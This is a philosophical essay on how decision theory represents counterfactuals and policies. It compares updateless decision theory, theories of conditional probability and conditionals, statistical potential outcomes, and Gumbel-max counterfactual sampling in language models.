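Demski's solution in *The Happy Dance Problem* is to give the agent beliefs about observation counterfactuals. The statement money □→ dance is supposed to represent what the agent's code does when its input is the money, and it passes the independence test. The only axiom Demski assumes about these statements is that if obs □→ act is true and the agent observes obs, then it takes the action act.

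In the Happy Dance problem, the agent's policy is independent of whether it gets the money. Since 80% of the agent's probability for getting the money goes to dancing, 80% of its probability for getting no money must go to money □→ dance. This splits the 0.5 probability of no money into 0.4 for money □→ dance and 0.1 for money □→ no dance. Conditioning on money □→ dance leaves 0.4 with money and 0.4 without it, while conditioning on money □→ no dance leaves 0.1 with money and 0.1 without it. The chance of money is 0.5 under either policy, so dancing is worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500.

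The axiom doesn't distinguish money □→ dance from the material conditional, which also satisfies it, since money → dance and money together imply dance. The two conditionals differ because money □→ dance can be false when the agent gets no money, and because the agent has a belief about how often it is false. The function representation allows money □→ dance to be false when the agent gets no money, but it doesn't supply the belief.

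This example, which is not Demski's, shows why the agent needs that belief. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to getting no money, 0.05 to getting the money and not dancing, and 0.45 to getting the money and dancing. These beliefs fit at least two different situations. In the first, the money is independent of the policy, as in the original Happy Dance problem. In the second, Omega reads the agent's code and gives the money to dancers with probability 0.9 and to non-dancers with probability 0.1.

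| | Money independent of policy | Omega favours dancers |
|---|---|---|
| Money, dancer | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Money, non-dancer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No money, dancer | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| No money, non-dancer | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Chance of money for a dancer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of money for a non-dancer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of dancing | $450 | $810 |
| Value of not dancing | $500 | $100 |

The agent should refuse to dance in the first situation and dance in the second. But agents' observations and actions have the same frequencies in both, because the situations differ only in the policies of agents that got no money. Any method that starts from the probabilities of observations and actions alone must therefore recommend the same choice in both situations and be wrong in one. Under the material conditionals, dancing is worth about $426 and not dancing about $91, so the agent would dance in both. Under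 the conditional-probability rule, the values are $450 and $500, so the agent would refuse in both.

Comparing dancing with not dancing requires one more number, the probability q that the agent gets no money but would have danced if it had. Dancing is worth $405/(0.45 + q) and not dancing is worth $50/(0.55 − q), so dancing is better if q is below about 0.44. The probabilities of observations and actions allow q to be anything from 0 to 0.5. Statisticians lack similar information when they ask how a patient would have responded to a treatment the patient did not get.

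This is a strong reason to say that policies need more than conditional probabilities, but a weaker reason to say that they need counterfactual facts. The second situation requires a variable, q, that exists whether or not the agent gets the money, affects Omega's payment, and determines whether the agent dances. This variable could be "the agent would dance if it got the money", but "line 2 of the agent's code returns dance" would give the same table. A non-realist could accept the table and insist that q is about code, but would still have to include q.

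### An agent that predicts itself correctly

One reader of *The Happy Dance Problem* objected that it is strange for the agent to initially give a probability of 0.4 to getting the money and dancing, since an updateless agent that reasons properly will presumably never do the happy dance. Demski called this a serious issue that he had not thought of when he wrote the post, and he discussed several possible replies.

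His first reply was that an updateless agent never revises its prior, so nothing guarantees that the prior describes the agent's own behaviour accurately. That explanation would not apply to an updateful agent that kept learning. Demski found the reply unsatisfying because being wrong about itself seems a particularly bad way for an agent to fail.

Suppose the agent must predict itself correctly. An agent that uses material conditionals then has two fixed points, which are sets of beliefs that lead it to act in a way that confirms them. If it is almost certain that it would dance, conditioning on money → no dance leaves almost no chance of money, so it values dancing at about $450 and not dancing at close to nothing, and it dances. If it is almost certain that it would not dance, it values not dancing at about $500 and dancing at close to nothing, so it does not dance.

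Demski agreed that the agent or its designer could seemingly fix this by choosing the better fixed point, which here is the one worth $500. But he pointed out that the agent would then be using a different counterfactual, because it would be asking which fixed point each policy would put it in. To work that out, it needs more than the single probability distribution it started with. In the example where Omega favours dancers, too, we can value the fixed points at $810 and $100 only because we already know that dancers get the money 90% of the time and non-dancers 10%.

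Choosing a fixed point can also go wrong if Omega predicts the agent in an unexpected way. In one idealised model, agents that predict each other all have access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Choosing a fixed point for the oracle gives the agent some control over a predictor that asks the oracle what the agent will do, but it might give the agent no control over a predictor that recomputes the oracle's answers itself, even if that predictor is just as accurate.

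Demski also considered a more radical reply, that perhaps an agent should not have probabilities for its own actions at all. If so, the Happy Dance problem would rest on the wrong kind of model, and adding observation counterfactuals would be too small a change. He still stood by the post as a warning about how not to define updateless reasoning. The objection seems to weaken the original example more than the main conclusion, because the example with two situations does not need a badly calibrated agent. The probabilities in it could belong to an outsider watching a mixed population of dancers and non-dancers.

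### Optimising over whole policies

The best-known formal version of updateless reasoning takes the consequences of each policy as given, so it does not condition on the policy. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) traces the idea of choosing whole policies back at least to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994.

When Dai's first version received an input, it chose the output with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs, rather than choosing a whole policy. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall policy, but then found an apparent counterexample. In a game of this kind, two copies of an agent receive the inputs 1 and 2, and each returns A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if the outputs differ and nothing if they match. A copy that considers only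 its own output has no reason to prefer A to B, and if both copies settle on A, they get nothing.

His corrected version, UDT 1.1, puts its input aside and compares all the complete assignments of outputs to inputs. Here there are four:

- 1 → A, 2 → A: $0
- 1 → A, 2 → B: $20 in total
- 1 → B, 2 → A: $20 in total
- 1 → B, 2 → B: $0

Both copies do the same calculation, so they choose the same assignment if they break ties the same way. Each copy then looks up its own input and returns the output listed for it. *UDT1.01*, a later post in a series on the theory, compares the first version to players who share a goal but choose their moves independently. Such players can reach an equilibrium where no player can improve the result by changing only its own move, even though a better combination of moves exists.

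McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. Let f be a function from inputs to outputs, E a possible history of the world, and U(E) the utility of that history. The expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the f with the highest expected utility and applies it to whatever input it receives. This is the function representation used directly as a tool for making decisions. If f assigns dancing to the money, then M gives a probability of 0.5 for money in the Happy Dance problem and 0.9 in the example where Omega favours dancers. The formula recommends the right policy in both cases.

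But it does so because someone has already put the right numbers into M. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition", and McAllister notes that Dai does not explain precisely how it works. Demski had considered the same shortcut in *The Happy Dance Problem*, which was to add a variable for the agent's policy and list the probability of everything else given each policy. He called this cheating, because filling in the list requires already knowing how to condition on a policy. He later conceded that observation counterfactuals have the same weakness. They make updateless reasoning well defined only if the agent starts with a basic policy variable and already knows how it correlates with everything else. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for instance, the agent must know from the start that one-boxing goes with a full box.

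In larger problems this is a lot to assume. For instance, an agent that chooses between two actions after each of ten coin tosses has 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. If the environment can respond to the entire policy, a complete description of the environment needs probabilities for every combination of policy and history. *UDT1.01* criticizes UDT 1.1 for being updateless only in the sense that all this information is in the problem description from the start, "with no explanation of where it comes from". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the related criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on logical counterfactuals in their theory but do not explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under them.

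A causal model could supply the missing correlations. A commenter on the Happy Dance post proposed a diagram with an arrow from the money to the agent, in which considering a different strategy means changing how the agent responds to the money. Demski replied that this would give the same results as the conditional-probability rule, so the agent would two-box in the transparent Newcomb problem. The commenter suggested that the agent could still one-box if it knew that Omega fully simulates it and treated the simulation as something it controls. Both agreed that the agent would then need a way to tell which parts of the model it controls, but neither could say what that would be.

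Dai suggested a different source for the correlations in his own comment on *The Happy Dance Problem*. He asked why Demski needed a new symbol, since Dai's original theory would express the policy as S('M') = 'H', meaning that the agent's code S returns "dance" when its input is "money". He had conjectured that an agent could condition on this as it would on any other logical statement, once there was a good theory of uncertainty about logic and mathematics. He guessed that, under such a theory, the correlation with the money would come from the part of Omega's computation that analyses S, which should be logically correlated with what S returns. If he is right, an agent could get the correlations by reasoning about what its code returns on inputs it never receives, without separate beliefs about counterfactuals.

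## What does a conditional probability say when its condition is false?

Demski thought P(act | obs) might suit a non-realist even better than the material conditional, because it is undefined when the observation is false. This relies on the usual formula,

P(pay | tails) = P(pay and tails) / P(tails),

which gives no value when P(tails) is zero. If the formula is what "conditional probability" means, a theorist who is certain of heads simply has no probability for paying given tails. If the formula is only a way of calculating conditional probabilities in ordinary cases, the theorist might still have one, and it would concern a situation that never arose.

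### Hájek's objection to the ratio

Andrei Kolmogorov included the ratio formula in his 1933 axioms for probability, and many philosophers have since called it a definition. Alan Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that people had the concept of conditional probability long before they had the formula, so the formula is an analysis of the concept and can be wrong. Suppose a coin landed heads at noon. At 12:01, the chance that it landed tails, given that it landed tails, should be 1, but the formula gives 0/0. Or suppose someone picks a point at random on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth. Given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is zero, and the formula again gives no answer.

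Hájek keeps the ratio formula as a constraint on conditional probability. If P(A and B) and P(B) both have exact values and P(B) is not zero, the probability of A given B must equal P(A and B)/P(B). Otherwise, the conditional probability may still have a value, but the ratio does not determine it.

His examples are convincing, but they are easier than the case at issue here. Logic settles the answer about the coin, and symmetry settles the answer about the equator. A theorist who has seen heads can't use either to work out how probable it is that the agent pays given tails. We can accept that some conditional probabilities are defined when their condition has probability zero without accepting that this one is.

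P(pay | tails) also keeps a value after heads if the agent never becomes completely certain of anything, because P(tails) then stays above zero. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, thinks this uncertainty is reasonable for ordinary people, who sometimes mistake their evidence, but not for an ideally rational agent, which never does.

Hájek also argues against the ratio definition from decision theory. Several philosophers hold that an agent deciding what to do need not, or even cannot, have probabilities for its own actions. The agent still needs the probability of each result given each action, which the ratio cannot supply without a probability for the action. This argument does not help with P(pay | tails), because there the condition is an observation and the probability is assigned to the action, so an agent with no probabilities for its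 own actions has no P(pay | tails) on any definition.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Hájek's proposal is to take conditional probability as basic and define ordinary probability as probability given something that must be true. Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi had already worked out axioms for this. In Popper's system, the axiom that replaces the ratio is

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

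If C is a necessary truth, this becomes P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). When P(B) is above zero, dividing by it gives the old ratio. Once the coin has landed heads, P(tails) is 0 and the equation becomes 0 = P(pay | tails) × 0, so the theorist can give P(pay | tails) any value from 0 to 1.

A theorist who learns that the coin landed heads does not automatically keep the old value of P(pay | tails), 0.6. One natural way to update is to add "heads" to every condition, but P(pay | tails) then becomes P(pay | tails and heads), whose condition is a contradiction. Popper's axioms give every statement a probability of 1 on a contradictory condition, so paying and refusing would both have probability 1. Rényi's axioms do not allow such conditions. To keep 0.6, the theorist needs two layers of belief. The first covers what might still be true, and the second, which covers tails, is used only for conditions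 that the first rules out.

Two theorists can therefore agree that the coin landed heads, and agree on every unconditional probability for the coin and the agent's action, but give P(pay | tails) different values in their second layers, 0.6 and 0.2. This value can vary while the observation stays the same, and that feature led Demski to call the function a realist representation. This is awkward for him, since in the same exchange he favoured an account like Hájek's for a non-realist agent, partly because of a decision problem called Troll Bridge. He preferred a version of conditional probability that is defined even when the observation is false.

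The non-realist can answer that the value is a fact about belief. On this view, only the claim "this theorist's probability for paying, given tails, is 0.6" can be true or false, and that claim describes the theorist. Betting supports this answer. If the coin lands tails, a conditional bet on paying given tails wins if the agent pays and loses if the agent refuses. If the coin lands heads, both theorists get their stakes back, so neither loses anything by having the wrong number.

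However, evidence can still count for or against the number. If the theorists open the agent's program and find that its second line returns "refuse", both should change their value to 0. The non-realist can reply that this evidence is about the program, and that a sensible person who supposes tails goes on believing what the program says. This seems a good reply for deterministic agents. It is harder to apply to the agent that tosses a second coin before deciding whether to pay, where the right value seems to be 0.5 because the second coin is fair, even though nobody ever tosses it. If there is an objective chance of 0.5 that the agent pays given tails, and that chance still exists after the first coin lands heads, it is a fact about the world that concerns an unrealised condition. Hájek intends his argument to cover objective chances as well as beliefs, so a non-realist has to accept it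 for beliefs but not for chances.

A non-realist can therefore take conditional probability as basic, as long as the probabilities are degrees of belief. But the non-realist can then no longer say that the question about tails has no answer after the coin lands heads, and has to explain why some answers are better than others.

### Lewis's triviality result

Stalnaker's *Probability and conditionals* (1970) calls conditional probabilities whose condition has zero probability "counterfactual probabilities". It also introduces conditional propositions, whose probability is supposed to equal the corresponding conditional probability. Such a proposition would be very useful to an updateless non-realist, because the agent could condition on it to evaluate the policy of paying, and its probability would be the familiar P(pay | tails), which seems to require no assumptions about unobserved cases.

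In 1976 Lewis proved that no proposition can play this role for every probability function, except in trivial cases. The coin example illustrates the proof. The three possible cases are heads (0.5), tails and the agent pays (0.3), and tails and the agent refuses (0.2). The agent never pays on heads, so P(pay) is 0.3. Suppose there is a proposition X whose probability equals P(pay | tails) whatever the theorist believes, provided tails has nonzero probability.

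1. At the start, P(pay | tails) is 0.3/0.5, so P(X) must be 0.6.
2. If the theorist learns only that the agent paid, the one remaining case is tails and paying. The probability of paying given tails is now 1, so P(X | pay) must be 1.
3. If the theorist learns only that the agent did not pay, the remaining cases are heads and refusing on tails. The probability of paying given tails is now 0, so P(X | not pay) must be 0.
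4. The probability of a proposition is the average of its probabilities in these two situations, weighted by how likely they are. So P(X) = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3.

P(X) cannot be both 0.6 and 0.3, so there is no such proposition. Steps 2 to 4 give P(X) = P(pay) whatever the numbers are, so X can exist only if P(pay | tails) = P(pay), which means that seeing tails does not change the probability that the agent pays. The other trivial cases are when the agent is certain to pay on tails or certain to refuse, since step 2 or step 3 then has nothing to condition on.

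One might object that nobody's total evidence is ever as vague as "the agent did not pay". In his 1986 paper, Lewis therefore proved a version in which the theorist conditions only on members of a finite set of mutually exclusive pieces of evidence. He proved another for people who are never certain of their evidence and update by Jeffrey's rule.

The result suits a non-realist who thinks a conditional does not state a fact. Ciardelli and Ommundsen, in *Probabilities of conditionals*, defend a view of this kind using the example of a fair die that has been rolled but not seen. The probability of "if it was low, it was a two" is intuitively 1/3, where "low" means 1, 2 or 3. Given that the roll was even, the same conditional is certain, since two is the only low even number. Given that the roll was odd, its probability is 0. Averaging 1 and 0 gives 1/2, not 1/3, yet all three judgments seem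 right. Ciardelli and Ommundsen conclude that the averaging rule in step 4 applies to propositions, and that a conditional of this kind is not a proposition. Its probability is how probable the outcome is once we suppose the condition. On this view, P(pay | tails) can be 0.6 although there is no fact that has a 0.6 probability of obtaining.

The same result is a problem for an updateless non-realist. Conditioning on a policy means discarding the outcomes where some proposition is false, and Lewis's proof seems to leave no suitable proposition. The agent could use the material conditional, but that would make it dance in the Happy Dance problem. It could instead adjust P(pay | tails) directly without changing the probability of tails, as the conditional-probability rule does, but then it would take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem.

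This argument has a gap. X had to match P(pay | tails) under every probability function, including those the theorist would have after learning what the agent did. An updateless agent has only its prior, so it needs only a proposition that matches P(pay | tails) under that prior. Lewis says that his proofs do not refute the view that a conditional expresses different propositions for people with different beliefs.

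### Van Fraassen's construction

Van Fraassen developed that view in 1976, in reply to Lewis. He used an endless series of worlds, each drawn at random with the probabilities that the theorist assigns to worlds. The series is like McNamara's sequences, except that the draws are independent and can repeat a world. The first world drawn is the actual one. "If tails, pay" is true if the agent pays in the first world of the series where the coin lands tails.

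If the actual world is a tails-world, this is just a matter of what the agent does. If it is a heads-world, we look at the second world, then the third, and so on until we reach tails. The probability of the conditional is therefore

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

For a given set of beliefs, the same sum gives every simple conditional "if A, then C" the probability it should have, P(A and C)/P(A).

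Lewis's proof fails at step 3. Suppose the theorist learns that the agent did not pay and discards only the series whose first world conflicts with this. The remaining series start with heads (probability 0.5) or with the agent refusing on tails (0.2). The conditional is true in 60% of those that start with heads, so its probability is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, where Lewis required 0. The average in step 4 is then 1 × 0.3 + 0.43 × 0.7, which is 0.6 as it should be.

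The conditional can have a probability of 0.43 only because each heads-series determines what the agent does on tails. The 0.5 for heads now splits into 0.3 for series where the agent pays in the first tails-world and 0.2 for series where it refuses, so we again have the realist's four cases.

The rest of the series works as a response function attached to the actual world. It determines an outcome for any condition with positive probability, whether or not the condition actually holds. Since the draws are independent, the worlds after the first do not depend on how the coin actually landed. "If tails, pay" therefore passes the independence test, just as A(tails) = pay does. As with McNamara's sequences, this independence helps in the Happy Dance problem but not when the agent's policy affects what it observes.

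Van Fraassen can use the four cases without being a realist, because the probabilities of the later worlds come from the theorist's beliefs. A theorist with 0.2 for P(pay | tails) would weight the same series differently. In *Probabilities of Conditionals* (2024), van Fraassen suggests that people with different probabilities may express different propositions with the same conditional, and that conditionals convey something about the speaker's beliefs. Lewis had objected in 1976 that, if so, people could not disagree about a conditional. In van Fraassen's example, Peter tells Paul that Paul would die if he jumped, and Paul denies it because he would never jump without a safety net. In van Fraassen's view, they disagree as people with different opinions do, one thinking so and the other not.

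The construction gives positive probability to some statements that a theorist could not reasonably condition on. For example, "the coin landed heads, and it is not the case that if it landed tails, the agent paid" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. But a theorist who became certain of it would give tails a probability of zero, so there would be no ratio for the conditional's probability to match. Van Fraassen compares such statements to G. E. Moore's paradox, in which "it is snowing and I do not believe that it is snowing" could be true but nobody could rationally believe it. He accepts this limit and argues that it is not specific to conditionals. For instance, "the die won't land on six, but the chance of a six is not zero" can be true, but being certain of it would mean being certain that something with a positive chance won't happen.

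The forbidden statement matters for agents, though, because it is roughly what a realist would say about an agent that saw heads but would have refused to pay on tails. A realist thinks anyone could find this out by reading the agent's program. Van Fraassen's theorist can think the statement 20% likely, but cannot learn that it is true without losing the match between conditionals and conditional probabilities. This is only a small problem for an updateless agent, since it never updates on its observations. But the agent forms its proposition by adding a response for the case that did not happen, and a non-realist still has to explain what that response represents.

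### Conditionals that are neither true nor false

Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1936 that a conditional is neither true nor false when its condition is false. "If tails, pay" is true if the coin lands tails and the agent pays, false if it lands tails and the agent refuses, and neither if it lands heads. Logicians call such conditionals trivalent because "neither" is a third value. This account seems to suit the non-realist, because it lets the conditional be neither true nor false in exactly the situation where the non-realist thinks there is no fact.

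Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024), in *Probability for Trivalent Conditionals*, develop the idea into a theory of probability. They define the probability of a sentence as

(weight of the cases where it is true) / (weight of the cases where it is true or false).

For "if tails, pay" this is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6, with no need to divide heads into two cases. Égré and colleagues justify the definition with the same conditional bet as before, where the bookmaker returns the stake if the coin lands heads. Once the theorist is certain of heads, no true or false cases remain, and their convention sets the probability to 1. "If tails, pay" and "if tails, refuse" then both have probability 1, so the theorist can't use either probability to express a view about what this particular agent would have done.

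Lewis's proof does not apply, because these probabilities do not follow the usual rules. The conditional has probability 1 given that the agent pays and 0 given that it does not, but its overall probability is not the weighted average of the two. Schwarz points out in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* that Lewis had a similar idea in a textbook he abandoned seven years before his proof. In that textbook, a conditional has the truth conditions of the material conditional but also presupposes that its condition holds, and one calculates its probability by first conditioning on that presupposition.

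The non-realist now has a sentence with the right probability, but conditioning on it does not give the right result. In the theory of Égré and colleagues, learning a simple conditional has the same effect as learning the material conditional. The reason lies in how they treat conditionals inside other conditionals. They define the probability of C given X as the probability of "if X, then C", even when X is itself a conditional. They also adopt a rule from William Cooper (1968) that an if-clause with the value "neither" works like a true one. Suppose the theorist learns "if tails, pay" and then asks how probable tails is. The relevant sentence is "if (if tails, pay), then tails":

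- heads (0.5): the inner conditional is neither true nor false and so works like a true one, and the coin did not land tails, so the whole sentence is false
- tails, and the agent pays (0.3): both parts are true, so the whole sentence is true
- tails, and the agent refuses (0.2): the inner conditional is false, so the whole sentence is neither

The probability of tails is therefore 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, but it should have stayed at 0.5. The material conditional gives the same figure, because learning it also rules out only the case where the agent refuses. An agent that used trivalent conditionals in the Happy Dance problem would again believe that refusing to dance makes the money less likely.

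De Finetti's own rule for such sentences treats an if-clause that is neither true nor false as if it were false. The heads case is then excluded as well, leaving only the case where the coin lands tails and the agent pays. This is worse, because learning "if tails, pay" would make the theorist certain of tails.

The problem extends beyond learning, because a policy is a combination of conditionals. The policy in the two-line program is "if heads, wait, and if tails, pay". One of the two conditionals always has a false condition, so its value is "neither", and whether the whole policy is true depends on how "and" treats that value. Égré and colleagues say that a true part and a "neither" part make a true whole. Under an older rule called strong Kleene, the whole is neither true nor false.

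| | Heads | Tails, pays | Tails, refuses | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material: tails → pay | true | true | false | 0.8 |
| Trivalent: if tails, pay | neither | true | false | 0.6 |
| Whole policy, rule of Égré and colleagues | true | true | false | 0.8 |
| Whole policy, strong Kleene rule | neither | neither | false | 0 |

Under the first rule, the policy is true whenever the agent's actual behaviour conforms to it. This includes every case where the coin lands heads and the agent waits, so the policy's truth doesn't distinguish agents that would pay on tails from agents that would not. Under the strong Kleene rule, no agent's policy can ever be true. Égré and colleagues reject that rule because two-part predictions can clearly turn out to be true, such as the prediction that John will go to the beach if tomorrow is sunny and to the museum otherwise. Their rule gives a sensible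 result for this prediction, since we check only what John does in the weather that comes. But if Omega's payment on heads depends on the policy's instruction for tails, the policy has to contain more than what the agent does when the coin lands as it actually does.

Schwarz has another objection to the rule of Égré and colleagues. Under the rule, adding a trivially true statement to "if tails, pay" would raise its probability from 0.6 to 0.8, although the addition contains no information. He thinks Lewis's abandoned theory could avoid this by letting a conditional joined to a trivial truth keep its presupposition, so that the probability stays at 0.6. The theory could also let two incompatible presuppositions cancel each other out. In a complete policy, "if heads, wait" presupposes heads and "if tails, pay" presupposes tails, so the presuppositions would cancel and the policy's probability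 would still be 0.8.

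## What does a function say that conditional probabilities leave open?

Many statisticians also use functions to reason about responses that nobody observes. In their models, each patient has one outcome for each possible treatment, and researchers observe only the outcome for the treatment the patient actually receives. Jerzy Neyman used this idea for field experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin developed it into a general method for studying causes in the 1970s.

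Philip Dawid, a statistician who thinks the potential-outcomes method is a mistake, describes it in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020). Let T be the treatment, with 1 for aspirin and 0 for nothing, and let Y be what happens to the patient's headache. The method assumes that two variables, the potential outcomes Y(1) with aspirin and Y(0) without it, exist together before anyone treats the patient. If we replace the treatment with an observation and the outcome with an action, Y(t) becomes A(obs), so the function representation is a list of an agent's potential outcomes.

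Two assumptions connect this list to conditional probabilities. The first, consistency, is that the outcome under the actual condition is the actual outcome. Statisticians write it as Y = Y(T), and for an agent it is act = A(obs). Bradley's Centring principle requires the same thing. Dawid points out that consistency assumes very little in an experiment where a researcher puts a tails coin in front of the agent, since A(tails) just means what the agent does in that case. It assumes more when a coin lands tails by itself, because it then requires the agent to respond to tails the same way however tails came about.

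The other assumption is ignorability, which says that A(tails) is independent of how the coin actually lands. Together they give

P(A(tails) = pay) = P(A(tails) = pay | tails) = P(pay | tails),

where the first step uses ignorability and the second uses consistency. In the example with two casinos, ignorability fails because paying agents are more common where tails is more common. That is why P(A(tails) = pay) was 0.45 while P(pay | tails) was 0.6. A statistician would correct this by averaging P(pay | tails) over the two casinos, as Skyrms's rule does. Alternatively, a researcher could decide at random which side of the coin each agent sees, which makes ignorability true by design.

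This reasoning uses A(heads) and A(tails) only one at a time. A function also specifies which value of A(heads) is paired with which value of A(tails), and conditional probabilities generally do not determine that pairing.

### Three agents with the same conditional probabilities

Suppose an agent pays or refuses whichever way the coin lands, and each action has a probability of 1/2 on each observation. There are four possible functions. Here are three ways to distribute probability among them, assuming that the function is independent of the coin:

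| | Always repeats | Always switches | Responds independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on both | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Pays on heads only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Pays on tails only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Refuses on both | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| P(pay \| heads) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(pay \| tails) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| If it paid on tails, chance that it would have paid on heads | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The conditional probabilities are the same in all three columns, but the answers in the last row could hardly be more different. No single run can tell the agents apart, because the coin lands only one way in each run. A long series of runs does not help either if the agent gets a new function each time, since the record will show half paying and half refusing on both heads and tails. (Van Fraassen's construction always gives the third column, because it draws the world that settles the unobserved response independently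 of the actual one.)

In this example, the conditional probabilities leave one number undetermined. If the function that pays on both has probability r, so does the function that refuses on both, and the other two functions each have probability 1/2 − r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Larger problems leave many more numbers undetermined. For the agent that chooses between two actions after each of ten coin tosses, 2,046 conditional probabilities describe its behaviour, but a distribution over its functions needs 2²⁰⁴⁶ − 1 numbers.

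Conditional probabilities leave less open as the agent becomes more predictable. If it pays with probability 0.9 on heads and 0.8 on tails, the probability that it would pay on both is between 0.7 and 0.8. If every conditional probability is 0 or 1, only one function fits.

Whether the gap matters depends on the calculation. It makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that pays on tails half the time can expect 0.5 × 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $2,475, whatever it does on heads. But it does matter if Omega instead pays $10 when the agent would have done the same thing had the coin landed the other way. This offer is worth $10 to the agent that always repeats, nothing to the one that always switches, and $5 to the one that responds independently.

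A theorist can close the gap by having the function return only probabilities. Battey and Edgar note in *Treatment effect* that statisticians disagree about what a potential outcome is. Imbens and Rubin treat it as fixed by the treatment and the individual, while Hernán and Robins treat it as random. If A(tails) and A(heads) each return only "pay with probability 1/2", all three agents have the same function, but the theorist can no longer say how Omega's $10 game should pay out.

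### The same run with another prompt

A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and separate code called a sampler picks one. The model's probabilities do not determine what the same run would have produced with a different prompt, because that also depends on the sampler.

Suppose a model can reply to a request for money with one of three tokens, and that changing the prompt changes their probabilities:

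| | "pay" | "refuse" | "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Changed prompt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

One kind of sampler lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, then draws a random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. With the original prompt, "refuse" covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, so the number 0.75 produces "refuse". With the changed prompt, "refuse" covers 0.2 to 0.7 and "wait" covers 0.7 to 1, so the same number produces "wait".

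The Gumbel-max method works differently. It starts from the model's logits, which are scores whose exponentials are proportional to the probabilities. It adds a separate random number, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the v with the largest value of (logit of v + noise for v).

Each token still comes up with exactly the probability the model gives it. The changed prompt multiplies the probability of "refuse" by about 1.67, of "wait" by 1.5, and of "pay" by 0.4. Because "refuse" becomes more likely relative to both alternatives, a run that produces "refuse" with the original prompt must produce it again when the sampler reuses the same noise with the changed prompt. With the first sampler, a third of the "refuse" runs become "wait" runs. Nobody could distinguish the two samplers by the tokens they produce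 for either prompt.

Oberst and Sontag introduced causal models based on this method in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would have done. Chatzi and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). They value a property called counterfactual stability, which means that an intervention switches the output from one token to another only if it makes the new token more likely relative to the old one. This is one way to require that the alternative run differ from the actual one no more than necessary, and it resembles Lewis and Stalnaker's use of closest worlds.

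Stability is a reasonable requirement, but it does not always determine the function. With two tokens, it leaves only one possibility. In the three-token example, it keeps every "refuse" run the same but allows anywhere from none to all of the "wait" runs to become "refuse" runs. The Gumbel-max method picks one of these possibilities, and the model's probabilities give no reason to think it is the right one.

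If the computer used Gumbel-max sampling and the noise was saved, we can find the alternative output by changing the prompt and running the model again with the same noise. If the noise wasn't saved, we can sample noise values that would have produced the actual text, as Ravfogel and colleagues do in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). They distinguish what this text would have been from what texts a modified model tends to produce, and only the first question depends on the noise.

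*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same idea to generate alternative versions of student writing, keeping the noise fixed while changing the model's input. The noise is part of a model of the student, since students don't choose words by adding Gumbel noise to a list of scores. The alternative essay may be useful, but it is hard to see what fact about the student would make it the one the student would have written.

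Even for a real sampler, holding the noise fixed is a choice. A sampler that takes its random numbers from the computer's clock might have drawn different ones if the user had taken longer to type the prompt. This is Goodman's problem about the match again. The sampler's code determines what follows from a given prompt and given noise, but not which noise to keep when we imagine another prompt.

### Dawid's case against counterfactuals

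Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, argued that statistics should do without functions of this kind. Nobody can observe both of a patient's potential outcomes, or check assumptions about how the two outcomes are related, yet a statistician's conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

If we count paying as 1 and refusing as 0, the effect of seeing tails instead of heads in a particular run is A(tails) − A(heads). The average effect is zero for all three agents, but the variance is 0 for the agent that always repeats, 1 for the agent that always switches, and 1/2 for the agent that responds independently. Dawid made a similar argument. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, a review of the debate, he showed that conclusions about the variance depend on assumptions about individual effects that data cannot identify.

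Dawid bases this criticism on what he calls Jeffreys's law, the principle that two models should lead to the same inferences if observation cannot distinguish them. Two such models give the same average effect but can give different variances, so inferences about the average satisfy the law while inferences about the variance violate it. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), he defends a minimalist philosophy of science "free of any distracting metaphysical inputs".

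Dawid's alternative begins with a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. The person needs two probability distributions, one for how long the headache will last with aspirin and one for how long it will last without it. Comparing them is enough to make the decision, and it does not matter how the two durations would be related for the same headache. Dawid calls these distributions hypothetical, not counterfactual, because neither conflicts with anything the person knows when deciding.

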